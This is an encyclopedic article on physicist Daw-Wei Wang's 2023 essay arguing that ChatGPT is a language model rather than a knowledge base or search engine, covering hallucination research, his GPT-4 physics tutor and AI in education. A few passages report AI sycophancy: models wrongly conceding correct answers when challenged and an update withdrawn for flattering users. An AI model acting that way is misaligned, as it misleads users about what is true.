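# Daw-Wei Wang's 2023 essay on what ChatGPT is and is not

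## The author, the essay and how it was received

In early 2023 Daw-Wei Wang (王道維), a physicist at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, wrote a Chinese essay for general readers about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. The essay is usually summarized as arguing that ChatGPT is a language model, not a knowledge base or a search engine. Searches of Wang's blog, the Taiwanese news site Storm Media (風傳媒) and the popular science site PanSci found no copy of the essay and no page that quotes it, so this summary can't be checked against Wang's own words. His later talks and posts are available, but they are evidence only of his later views.

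### Language models, knowledge bases and search engines

A language model is a program trained on text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. People in Taiwan often call this 文字接龍, after a word-chain game in which each player continues from where the last one stopped. Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, used the comparison in a radio interview that appears in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *只要掌握指令,就能掌舵AI*. He put the training text at up to 300 billion words and likened the choice of each new word to a roll of dice. Likely words come up more often than unlikely ones, but the choice is still random, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

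A knowledge base is a store of facts that someone can look up, check and correct one by one. A search engine finds existing documents that match a query and points to their source.

A mistake from early 2023 shows how a knowledge base, a search engine and a language model differ. Allan Yiin describes it in *ChatGPT的影響、應用與挑戰*, a set of slides on a Taiwanese government training site. When Google's chatbot, Bard, was asked about the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope, its answer credited the telescope with the first photograph of a planet outside the solar system. According to NASA, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took that picture. In a knowledge base, the fact would be in one entry, where an editor could correct it. A search engine would have returned a page, perhaps NASA's, and the reader could have seen who wrote it. Bard produced a well-formed but false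 sentence. This is commonly called a hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source.

### Wang before ChatGPT

Wang trained as a physicist, not a computer scientist. According to *王道維 教授*, his staff page in National Tsing Hua University's physics department, he earned his first degree in physics there in 1995 and a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2000. After postdoctoral posts at Maryland and Harvard, he returned to Tsing Hua, where he has been a full professor since 2010. Most of his papers are in theoretical condensed matter physics, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles behave. He specializes in gases of atoms or molecules cooled to near absolute zero.

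From 2018 he put more of his effort into machine learning, at first applying it to other people's data as much as to his own field. Some of his papers from 2021 and 2022 describe programs that identify young stars from their light, tell the input end of a nerve cell from its output end, and infer the inside of a collapsing star from gravitational waves. Tsing Hua's *王道維*, a second profile kept by its general education centre, lists an approved US patent application that Wang filed with Ya-Lun Li and Yun-Hsien Lin for a method of training a decision-making model on natural-language text. So he had worked on machine learning from ordinary language before ChatGPT existed, though on a narrower task than open conversation.

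Wang holds two other university posts relevant to the essay. He has been deputy director of the research centre on AI for the humanities and social sciences since September 2021 and has run the counselling centre since 2016. He also teaches general education courses, including one on everyday physics for students who will not become physicists, so he has practice explaining technical subjects to people outside the field. The physics department's page links to a personal blog on the Taiwanese platform udn under the label "non-research articles", which is a likely place to find an essay of this kind.

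### ChatGPT as its first readers in Taiwan met it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Dana Mackenzie, *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, *Engineering*, 2023). It was free to anyone who registered, and it handled Chinese from the start. The presenter Huang Chao-hui (黃兆徽) said that more than 100 million people had used it within two months, in an interview printed in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI究竟會強到什麼程度*.

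Much of the early coverage presented ChatGPT as a new way of looking things up. The Taiwanese technology site koc.com.tw introduced it in *OpenAI 推出超神 ChatGPT 聊天機器人*, with a headline saying that people with questions would no longer go to Google. The reviewer asked whether it spoke Chinese, and it replied that it did. The reviewer then typed that they wanted a higher salary, and ChatGPT suggested seeking a promotion and acquiring more professional skills. The advice is sound, but no one would need a source for it, so the test was unlikely to show how a chatbot differs from a search engine. An opinion column of 11 December in the Taipei Times (2022) went further, suggesting that ChatGPT might be most useful for giving better answers than Google, which could be a financial disaster for Google.

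In January 2023, ChatGPT could not search the web. Everything it wrote about the world came from its training on text that ended in September 2021. A user who asked about Taiwan's local elections of November 2022 was asking about something that happened more than a year after that text ended, but the manner of ChatGPT's replies did not show the gap. *ChatGPT*, a set of slides from the National Changhua University of Education, lists two misunderstandings that followed. Some users believed that the program copied its answers from the training data, and others believed that it looked for them online. To counter the second belief, the slides show a request for a website, with a note that the site does not exist.

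Lee addressed a third misunderstanding in his National Taiwan University course slides, *對 ChatGPT 的常見誤解*. It was that the developers had written ChatGPT's replies in advance, so a request for a joke would return one from a stored collection.

Wang was one of several people in Taiwan making much the same correction in the first half of 2023. Lee said in his radio interview that ChatGPT "is not a search engine" (它不是搜尋引擎), and the Changhua slides have nearly the same sentence. Without a date for Wang's essay, it is unclear who made the point first. The order may not matter much, because the point follows directly from how such programs work and any specialist could have made it.

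Chien Lee-feng (簡立峰), a former head of Google in Taiwan, said in an interview in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI讓我們八十分才算及格!如何面對真正「電腦」時代* that a large language model works on a completely different principle from Google's search. He also said there that people could think of ChatGPT as an advanced search engine, because it spares them the reading and sorting. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about how the model works and the second is about what the user gets from it. A general reader who heard only the second would have been left with the very idea Lee was trying to correct.

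Yang and Shan (2023) reported in *Taiwan to develop its own ChatGPT* that by mid-February the science minister, Wu Tsung-tsong, had announced plans for a version in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. He worried that systems trained to give biased information might otherwise dominate. Many people would have been ready to read an essay on what ChatGPT is by a physicist who also helped to run an AI research centre.

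### Publication and circulation

It is unclear whether many people read the essay. Its title may be 「當Google遇上ChatGPT」 ("When Google meets ChatGPT"), with a subtitle about the psychology of language understanding, but no available page confirms this. The title is plausible because journalists were constantly mentioning Google and ChatGPT together at the time, and the subtitle would suit Wang, a physicist who directs a counselling centre and lists psychology among the fields to which he applies AI. The only available date is "early 2023". The place of first publication, the length and any reprints are unknown.

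No view count, share count, reprint, newspaper quotation or interview based on the essay has come to light to support some descriptions of it as "widely shared". No praise or criticism from readers has come to light either.

The nearest available figures are for a blog post that Wang published on 6 October 2024, *「AI虛擬知識」才是核心問題,需要改變既有的教育理念*, which had 1,302 views and five recommendations at some point after May 2025. All eight of its comments came from one account, which posted them within two hours and attached advertisements. If the 2023 essay appeared only on the blog and did about as well, it had a modest readership. The comparison is weak because the later post is a short argument about teaching methods, published when ChatGPT was nearly two years old. An essay explaining the program to a curious public in its first months could easily have had many times as many readers.

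In two later works, Wang cites a different essay from his blog, 「迎接『後知識時代』的來臨」 ("Welcoming the arrival of the 'post-knowledge era'"), and not the ChatGPT essay. He cites it twice in *從物理課的虛擬助教到人社領域的指令工程* (2023), his slides for a talk that year at ROCLING, a Taiwanese conference on computational linguistics, and again in the October 2024 post, where he notes that it appeared in Storm Media. The "post-knowledge" essay sets out his idea of "AI virtual knowledge", text that a language model generates and a user can consult but whose correctness nobody guarantees. The slides and the post are both about education, so he may have left out the ChatGPT essay only because the other was more relevant.

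The claim that the essay was "widely shared" currently has no support, though it could still be true. People can share a text in thousands of private messages that a search would not find, and news sites take old pages down. Until there is evidence for the claim, it would be a mistake to draw conclusions from it, such as that the essay shaped how people in Taiwan understood ChatGPT.

### The universities' response in the same months

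Wang's own university, Tsing Hua, set up a working group on ChatGPT in February 2023, at about the time of the essay, but no source credits the essay with any part in this. The essay has no exact date, so it is unclear whether it came before the group's first meeting. When Tsing Hua announced its guidelines, it said it had formed the group because ChatGPT, which had appeared at the end of the previous year, had shaken up teaching. The university later described itself as the first in the country to set up such a group. Wu Yung-hsien (巫勇賢), the dean of academic affairs, convened the group, which included two students and a representative from every college, from nuclear science to the arts.

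On 1 May the university published the resulting guidelines on working with AI, learning with it and becoming competent in its use. Tsing Hua called them the first in Taiwan to explicitly aim to develop students' AI literacy. They advise teachers and students to use AI products openly and take responsibility for that use. They also suggest uses for teachers, such as subtitling course videos, preparing slides and drafting lesson plans and syllabuses. The university's president, W. John Kao (高為元), said that rote learning no longer had any point and that students needed to be able to combine and analyse what they knew.

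Wang Li-jung (王俐容), associate dean of academic affairs at National Central University, recalled that many institutions in Taiwan and abroad had banned ChatGPT for fear that students would use it to write their papers and assignments. National Central University's *Chat GPT 教學與學習探索面面觀 學會思考與善用科技* reports that the university decided against a ban because it expected students to need the tool for study and later at work, though it wanted supporting measures to go with it. It opened a lecture series on 18 April 2023 with a lecture on teaching the humanities and social sciences. Shih Ju-ling (施如齡), a professor there who helped to organise the series, remarked that the general education centre and the college of Hakka studies, rather than the science or engineering faculties, had put on the first formal lecture on ChatGPT she attended.

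Wang was in a similar position at Tsing Hua, as a physicist whose AI centre serves the humanities. His documented part in the university's response begins in the autumn. *開學了 清華大學 AI 虛擬助教上線* (2023), a Tsing Hua release for the new term in September, mentions the working group and the guidelines, then introduces an AI teaching assistant that Wang and his students had built for his first-year physics course. It does not mention the essay.

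## Why a language model is not a knowledge base or a search engine

Wang's essay is usually said to argue that a language model is neither a knowledge base nor a search engine. A language model doesn't store each fact as an entry, as a knowledge base does, and it writes new text instead of returning existing material, as a search engine does. This is the standard technical argument; Wang's own examples are unknown. He did state its conclusion in his October 2024 blog post, where he wrote that AI can't guarantee that the knowledge it offers is correct.

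Both misconceptions were in circulation that year. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's article *數感實驗室創辦人賴以威給爸媽的ChatGPT教育指南*, based on an interview with the mathematics educator Lai I-wei (賴以威), called ChatGPT a "database" (資料庫) that covers both the arts and the sciences. Its example was a rhyming English poem that ChatGPT had written to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The example fits the description poorly, because a database could return such a poem only if someone had already stored it. The centre's notes for another interview, *語意分析、網路聲量有新的數據解讀*, compared ChatGPT to a librarian on call 24 hours a day who fetches material for the user, but a librarian can fetch only material that already exists.

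### How the program produces a sentence

In his radio interview, Hung-yi Lee divided the making of ChatGPT into three stages, the longest of which is pretraining. The program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training procedure then slightly adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it would give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. The procedure repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, had 175 billion weights.

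The word-chain game shows what the trained program does. Given 我 ("I"), it may add 是 ("am"). Given 我是, it may add 貪, then 吃, then 蟲, and the result is 我是貪吃蟲, "I am a glutton". For a text of n pieces, w1 to wn, the probability of the whole is

P(w1…wn) = ∏ P(wi | w1…wi−1)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of the five-character sentence is therefore the product of five probabilities, one for each character given the characters before it. In a conversation, those earlier characters include the user's question and all the earlier turns that fit in the program's input. In an example from Lee's course slides, he asks about a course without mentioning machine learning again, and ChatGPT's reply is still about a machine learning course.

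The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or where it came from. True sentences often get high probabilities because people wrote them down many times, but this indirect connection between probability and truth weakens as a subject gets more obscure.

The other two stages adjust the same probabilities. Human annotators first give the program examples of good replies to train on. Then people judge its replies as good or bad, and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely. This is how OpenAI turned a program that continues any text into one that answers questions politely and refuses some of them. This training can also improve accuracy, since annotators mark down errors they notice. But an annotator who doesn't know the date of a minor battle may well prefer a confident wrong date to an admission of ignorance.

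Science Focus, a science magazine from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, illustrates the generation step with GPT-2, an older and simpler model. Given the opening "The best thing about AI is its ability to", GPT-2 produces a list of possible next words with their probabilities. Stephen Wolfram used the same opening in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023). The likeliest word in his example, "learn", had a probability of only 4.5%, followed by "predict" at 3.5% and "make" at 3.2%. These low probabilities don't matter, because any of those words makes a reasonable sentence.

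Much of what impressed people about ChatGPT was its replies to questions with many good answers. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times of 30 April 2023 described how a father told ChatGPT that it was speaking to a small child, then passed on his daughter's question about what happens when the lights go out. ChatGPT replied that the dark can be a little scary and suggested a night light. Hundreds of other answers would have been just as good. The piece argued that the technology might work better as an emotional companion than as part of a search engine. ChatGPT is more likely to go wrong when only one continuation is right.

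### Two questions, one well known and one obscure

The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from Wang. Suppose a user asks for the capital of a large country, and the program gives one city a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over others. The user then asks where a minor nineteenth-century official was born, and the program gives four towns probabilities of 0.3, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.2. Suppose also that the most likely answer is correct in both cases.

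If the program picks at random according to these probabilities, it gets the capital wrong 10% of the time and the birthplace wrong 70% of the time. The user can't see this difference in the writing. The program continues the sentence to fit whichever town it picked, so "He was born in X, the son of a merchant" reads equally well with any of the four towns.

Lee compared the choice of each word to a roll of dice, but randomness is only part of the problem. The larger part is that the program has too little information to tell the four towns apart. Developers can set a model to always choose the most likely piece, which would remove every error in this example, but only because the example assumes that the most likely answer is right. If the official was born in the town with a probability of 0.28, the same setting would give the wrong answer every time, even if a user asked again to check.

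Asking several times does help when the choice is random. Two independent answers about the capital agree at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), while two about the birthplace agree about 26% of the time (0.3² + 0.28² + 0.22² + 0.2²). Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated a wide spread of meanings as a warning. The method can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. In his interview, Lee mentioned a related experiment in which researchers had two copies of ChatGPT question each other and got more accurate answers.

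*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical account of why language models get obscure facts wrong. It considers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so it must appear in the training text often enough for a model to learn it. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

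### What a record or a page gives the user

With a knowledge base, by contrast, software would find the official's birthplace by looking up the person's record and reading the "birthplace" field. If the record was missing or the field was empty, it would return nothing. The entry might be wrong, but everyone would get the same wrong answer.

Unlike a database, a language model does not store facts in separate fields that can be left empty or edited. Its makers can update it by training it further or replacing it. According to I-Shou University's timeline of ChatGPT's development, the version OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023 had knowledge up to April 2023. The original version's training text ended in September 2021, so for most of a year ChatGPT's stored knowledge did not change, regardless of what users told it.

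Wang's students noticed another difference in autumn 2023 while using his AI teaching assistant, which ran on OpenAI's model. In a comment Wang included in his ROCLING slides, one student described asking why the third term of a calculation was 5x². The assistant apologized for a mistake it hadn't made, recalculated, and got 5x² again. The student added that it sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. Looking up a record or asking "why?" about it doesn't change the record. In a language model, however, the question becomes part of the text that determines the next words, and in human writing an apology often follows a challenge.

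The Changhua slides explain that ChatGPT can't guarantee correctness because its answers come from inference. A search engine can't guarantee correctness either, since Google also finds false pages. But a search engine gives the reader a source to judge, perhaps a county archive or an anonymous forum. A false sentence from a language model may have no author anywhere, so there is nobody whose reliability the reader could judge.

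### Lee's warning and Chien's comparison

Lee and Lee-feng Chien, the former head of Google in Taiwan, agreed on how ChatGPT works but gave the public different advice. Lee warned that ChatGPT does not automatically search a database and that very specialized questions are hard for it, especially when they involve checking facts. He suggested treating it as an assistant and giving it precise instructions, such as whether it may change the wording of a text or should correct only the grammar.

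Chien compared ChatGPT to an advanced search engine, but he knew the difference well. He had written his doctoral thesis on language models more than thirty years earlier, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」* (2023).

Chien's own cautions in the interview show a weakness in the comparison. He said that ChatGPT was unsuitable for train times, because its training data were not current, and that it might make something up when the model held nothing relevant. Train times are among the easiest things to find with an ordinary search engine, so a more advanced one should be able to find them too. Chien was also glad to spare people the reading and sorting, but they would notice who wrote a page and when while doing that work.

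In his defence, the interview came out around October 2023, when some chatbots could already search the web. "Advanced search engine" was a much more accurate description of those products than it had been of ChatGPT in January. Lee's version was still the safer one to remember for someone who wanted to avoid being misled.

### Models do store facts

One objection to Wang's claim is that a language model must contain knowledge, or it couldn't answer so many questions correctly without looking anything up. Researchers had evidence for this well before ChatGPT. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the word the model rated most likely was correct. The models had learned only to predict missing words, yet the best one, Google's BERT, did about as well on some kinds of fact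 as systems built to extract facts from text, though it did much worse on others.

Later work examined the models' internal workings. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the representation of California, it produced "Sacramento". So "it only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to what happens inside a model, which can predict well by storing facts and combining them.

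This is a good objection to the idea that language models contain no knowledge, but it doesn't make them knowledge bases in the sense of separate facts that someone can look up, check and correct. Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. In a database, one record linking the two people would answer both questions. Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing one fact in a model often failed to update the facts that depend on it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give directions to it from a Paris metro station.

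The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Think of Language Models Like ChatGPT as a "Calculator for Words"* (2023) that ChatGPT's model, though huge, is not large enough to retain every exact fact from its training text. Larger models have since come to retain more, and they can easily answer many questions that were obscure for ChatGPT in 2023. They still can't retain everything, and how a model responds when asked about a fact it hasn't retained matters a great deal to the user.

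A language model could decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the Claude model they studied tended to decline by default, but a signal for familiar names suppressed this tendency. The model normally declined to answer questions about an invented person, but made up an answer when the researchers artificially activated that signal. Hallucination can happen when a name activates the signal because it appeared in the training data, but the model learned little about the person. Training often encourages guessing. According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines to answer, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

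The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when asked factual questions. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining. It calls this share the "hallucination rate".

This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly. With a rate of 60%, it would guess wrongly on 18 of the other 30 and decline 12, so 18% of all its responses would be wrong. With a rate of 10%, it would guess wrongly on three. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero. How often a model guesses depends partly on how its developers train it, and next-word prediction doesn't set a particular rate.

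### Chatbots that search the web

Another objection is that the distinction between chatbots and search engines went out of date almost immediately. Microsoft launched a version of Bing that used an OpenAI model in February 2023, at about the time of Wang's essay. On 23 March, OpenAI introduced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use outside services. On 10 May, Google announced that its search page would also show AI answers with a list of the web pages behind them. The Chinese-language newsletter *大語言模型解鎖了最困難的問題* noted that Google's chatbot Bard could already reach the web without a plug-in, though it did not yet support Chinese. The newsletter also predicted that website owners would start competing to be cited in AI answers, as they had long done to rank high in search results.

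ChatGPT got a built-in search feature on 31 October 2024. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from it or when the user asks. It rewrites the question as one or more queries and sends them to search providers. It may send more specific queries after getting the first results. The reply includes links to sources.

In the formula, the text of the retrieved pages is added to the words that come before the answer. If a page gives the official's birthplace, the probability of that town might rise from 0.3 to nearly 1. Willison lists answering a question from paragraphs supplied by the user among the things language models do well, and a chatbot connected to a search engine supplies the paragraphs itself. This is a large improvement on answering from the weights alone, and it solves Chien's problem with train times if the search finds the current timetable.

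A chatbot with web search contains a search engine, but its language model still writes the answer. The model can pick a bad page, misrepresent a good one, or add something from its weights that no page supports. Liu, Zhang and Liang checked the citations from Bing's chatbot and three others in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

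For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested eight chatbots with search, including ChatGPT. They gave each one excerpts from news articles and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. ChatGPT identified 134 of 200 articles incorrectly and signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies. Current models may do much better, and finding the source of an excerpt is harder for a chatbot than citing a page it has just retrieved. But this is a basic task for a search engine, and in early 2025 ChatGPT could not do it reliably even with search added.

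## What the essay said about ChatGPT's strengths, limits and social effects

Wang discussed the strengths, limits and social effects of AI in several works from autumn 2023 to early 2025, and tried some of his ideas on his own students. The views below come from these later works, not the essay.

### What Wang thought AI was good for

In his October 2024 post, Wang divided the uses of generative AI in education into three kinds: getting correct and reliable answers (正確可靠), coming up with ideas (創意發想) and practical convenience (方便實用). He took the division from his "post-knowledge" essay. He thought using AI for ideas or convenience was almost always good, because it saves teachers and students a lot of mechanical work. In his view, only the demand for reliable answers really affected learning, because AI can't guarantee them.

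Wang's ROCLING slides give an example of using ChatGPT for ideas. It comes from a course on science, technology and society taught by Lin Wen-yuan (林文源), the director of Wang's AI centre. The students were reading about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, in Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Groups asked ChatGPT who had supported the theory, what evidence they had offered and which instruments had produced it. They combined the replies with clues from the text, their own experience and Google searches. According to the slides, the discussion was broader and deeper than before, when it had been hard for every group to produce such rich results.

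That is a teacher's impression, though a believable one. Wang's categories also overlap in this example. The group used ChatGPT to stimulate discussion but also relied on it for facts, because "Who supported the phlogiston theory?" has right and wrong answers. The exercise worked partly because Lin had the students check things elsewhere.

In September 2023, the centre published 15 kinds of ready-made prompt for humanities and social science courses. Students could use them to translate or reword a difficult passage, compare two articles, outline a report or plan their reading. With one prompt quoted in Tsing Hua's release, students could ask ChatGPT to list the people in a network of accessible facilities, using only the articles they had supplied.

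### AI virtual knowledge and the "post-knowledge era"

The usefulness of "AI virtual knowledge" depends partly on the reader. Wang's definition in the slides requires users to supply suitable assumptions of their own to understand the reply. For example, if a model gives a formula for a falling object that ignores air resistance, a physicist will notice the omission and know when the formula applies, but a beginner may use it for a feather.

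How users should treat ChatGPT's text depends on the subject. Wang contrasted science and engineering, where answers are meant to be absolute and can be verified objectively, with the humanities and social sciences, which need interpretations from several angles. A physics student can check a solution by putting it back into the equation, while a student reading Kuhn can ask for competing interpretations and argue about them. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since historians also need correct dates, but it explains why Tsing Hua built a tutor for physics and a set of prompts for the humanities.

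Wang used the term "post-knowledge era" (後知識時代) for the way knowledge would now spread. His diagram of the older arrangement includes researchers, educators, learners, the physical world and the internet, and the newer one adds AI virtual knowledge. A student can now get an explanation that no researcher or teacher has seen or had a chance to correct.

Wang also saw a near contradiction between AI and education. Developers optimize AI to complete a task from start to finish, but education is about the person. A student who hands in a flawless derivation written by ChatGPT has completed the task but may have learned nothing. Wang wanted teachers to widen the scope of learning so that students would set their own direction and pace, with AI helping them reach their goals. He warned that students who stayed passive would become lazier because of AI's convenience and end up mediocre and replaceable.

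This warning is hard to reconcile with Wang's claim a year later that convenience is almost always good and that only reliability matters for learning. His 2023 position seems better, because even an AI that never made a mistake would let students skip the work, and might make skipping it more tempting.

### The physics course with an AI assistant

Wang's main practical test was his first-year physics course in autumn 2023, which used an AI assistant called 小TAI, or "Little TAI" in English (NTHU, 2023, *NTHU's AI Virtual Assistant Makes Its Debut in Fall 2023*). TAI stands for "Teaching Assistant Intelligence". The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4, with hidden instructions that Wang's team had written to keep it on the course material. When a student asked whether 小TAI had an Instagram account, it gently steered the conversation back to physics, according to the university's release.

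Ou Yu-en (歐予恩), a master's student who designed the platform, gave 小TAI the character of a lively, funny third-year student, and made her a woman. According to Wang's slides, this was meant to counter stereotypes about gender and ability in science, and to make both men and women more willing to ask questions. The assistant appeared beside the course notes on a web page. It could work through a formula, write practice questions, hold a Socratic dialogue, or produce Python code for a calculation or graph. Students could start these functions from examples on the page, so they didn't have to learn to write good prompts first.

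There were two practical reasons for building it. First-year physics needs a lot of calculus, which Wang says Taiwan's current school curriculum does not introduce in the final year. Ou pointed out that courses like this can have more than a hundred students and too few human assistants.

Wang first explained in class how ChatGPT works, then taught the students to use the system. Some homework questions required 小TAI, and human assistants demonstrated it in the exercise classes. Wang encouraged students to use AI while learning but mostly graded what they could do without it. He banned 小TAI from exams, which remained on paper, but let students use it to write a project report that counted as a make-up exam.

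According to the slides, the assistant stopped once because it had passed a preset monthly limit of $120, and the team switched it off for the midterm on 12 October. For a class of about a hundred, the limit is a little over a dollar per student per month. This is very cheap for a tutor, but a stoppage would still have been a nuisance when some of the homework depended on it.

The student who asked 小TAI about the term 5x² complained more generally about its habit of apologizing. Students often wanted only more detail, and the needless apologies made them take longer to work out whether 小TAI was right. The student also wrote that 小TAI had improved a great deal since the start of the course, and that the team quickly fixed many of the problems students reported.

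The slides report experience and feedback, not a controlled trial, and don't compare the exam scores of students who used 小TAI with those of similar students who didn't. Wang concluded that 小TAI "should" be clearly effective for independent study if it kept pace with the teaching, and that students' dependence on AI needed further observation. His October 2024 post refers readers to a separate article about the assistant's effect on university physics teaching.

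*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a controlled trial of a similar tutor at Harvard in the same autumn. In it, 194 physics students studied one topic with a GPT-4 tutor at home and another in an active-learning class, with the order reversed for half of them. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The researchers had given the tutor step-by-step solutions, so it did not have to work out the physics itself. The result makes Wang's optimism about 小TAI more plausible, but the trial covered only two lessons and tested students soon after each one.

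### Which of the limits have gone away

Wang wrote that ChatGPT's answers are not guaranteed to be correct. Of the limits described in the essay, this one comes closest to being inherent in language models. Better training and web search make errors rarer, but they don't guarantee a correct answer.

The needless apologies have more to do with how companies train their chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues challenged five AI assistants on their answers by saying, in effect, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions. The researchers traced part of the problem to the human ratings used in training, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to a correct one. The problem persisted into April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o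 model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Calculation errors were mostly a weakness of 2023 models. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The calculus in a first-year physics course is far easier than those problems. Students today have much less reason to worry about whether the assistant can do the calculation than about whether it will keep to a correct result.

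In the slides, Wang also wrote that AI had no training data for traditional Chinese or regional knowledge, and so was not suited to giving correct answers in the humanities. This was an exaggeration, because ChatGPT could not have written traditional Chinese without being trained on some. But he was right that a model trained mostly on English would contain less information about a Taiwanese township than about an American city. This limit comes from the choice of training text, and a chatbot that can search the web can often get around it if the information is online.

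### Who would gain and who would lose

Wang made his most specific prediction when he launched 小TAI. He told the new students that those who were not so strong in their subject but good at using AI would benefit most from this way of learning and be better prepared for future challenges in society.

The slides explain why with a chart that sorts students by how well they learn in the traditional way and how well they use AI. Students good at both will be the most capable of the next generation, but they don't necessarily gain the most from the assistant. Students who learn well but use AI badly can already do well in their subject without it. Those who struggle with the subject but use AI well gain the most, because they can improve their results. Wang suggested that students weak at both get to know their own abilities better and find a more suitable field.

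Wang also expected the skill of using AI to carry over between fields more easily in the future. If so, exams that exclude AI will select different people from those who do well in later work. His own course had such exams, though students got some credit for working with AI in the make-up report.

Later evidence is less encouraging for weaker students. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting found in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) that language models widened the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge. Wang was talking about weaker students with a particular skill, so this doesn't refute the essay, but such students may be uncommon because noticing a wrong answer or asking a good follow-up question takes some knowledge of physics.

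The same study supports his warning about passive learners. Students who had the model produce solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood more.

### Should students explore with AI on their own?

By October 2024, Wang had become impatient with efforts to fit AI into existing theories of teaching. He argued in his post that these efforts only built another robot teacher to do the current teacher's job, and brought AI's errors and hallucinations into the classroom. He preferred to create a good environment and encourage students to teach themselves with AI, exploring widely until they found something they wanted to pursue in depth. He believed this would work better than deliberate guidance and have longer-lasting effects.

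He explained the idea by comparing students to AI. In conventional teaching, they are like an early AI program, whose rules engineers write by hand. In his alternative, they are like a neural network, which adjusts its own internal numbers as it learns from data. AI virtual knowledge supplies the data, and the teacher chooses the subject, level and setting, much as an engineer chooses a network's training settings.

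The comparison has a weakness that Wang didn't discuss. A neural network improves because its training procedure measures each error and corrects for it. A student exploring with a chatbot gets no such correction unless someone or something, such as a teacher, an exam or an experiment, checks the work.

Wang wrote that the idea might suit only some students, such as those who enjoy learning actively, and that it could have bad effects.

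In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with either an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

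The experiment did not quite test Wang's proposal, because the participants were schoolchildren doing assigned exercises, not motivated students following their own interests. It is still a reason to doubt the proposal as a general method, since the "robot teacher" he complained about did much better than the unguided chatbot. His own 小TAI, with its hidden instructions and Socratic dialogues, was closer to the robot teacher.

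### The same worry outside the university

Wang applied his ideas to religion in *AI應用於讀經或信仰問答的挑戰* (2025), an article for a Christian monthly about using AI to read the Bible and answer questions of faith. He did not object to churches using AI to translate, plan courses or design posters. He was concerned that some pastors wanted a chatbot trained on or supplied with approved material so that its answers would be doctrinally "pure".

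He gave three reasons against it. People might treat its answers as absolute, even though a user's wording can skew them or reinforce a bias. Believers who already tended to follow slogans would rely on quick answers and think less for themselves. And a wealthy church could use such a chatbot to shut out other traditions and hide its own failings.

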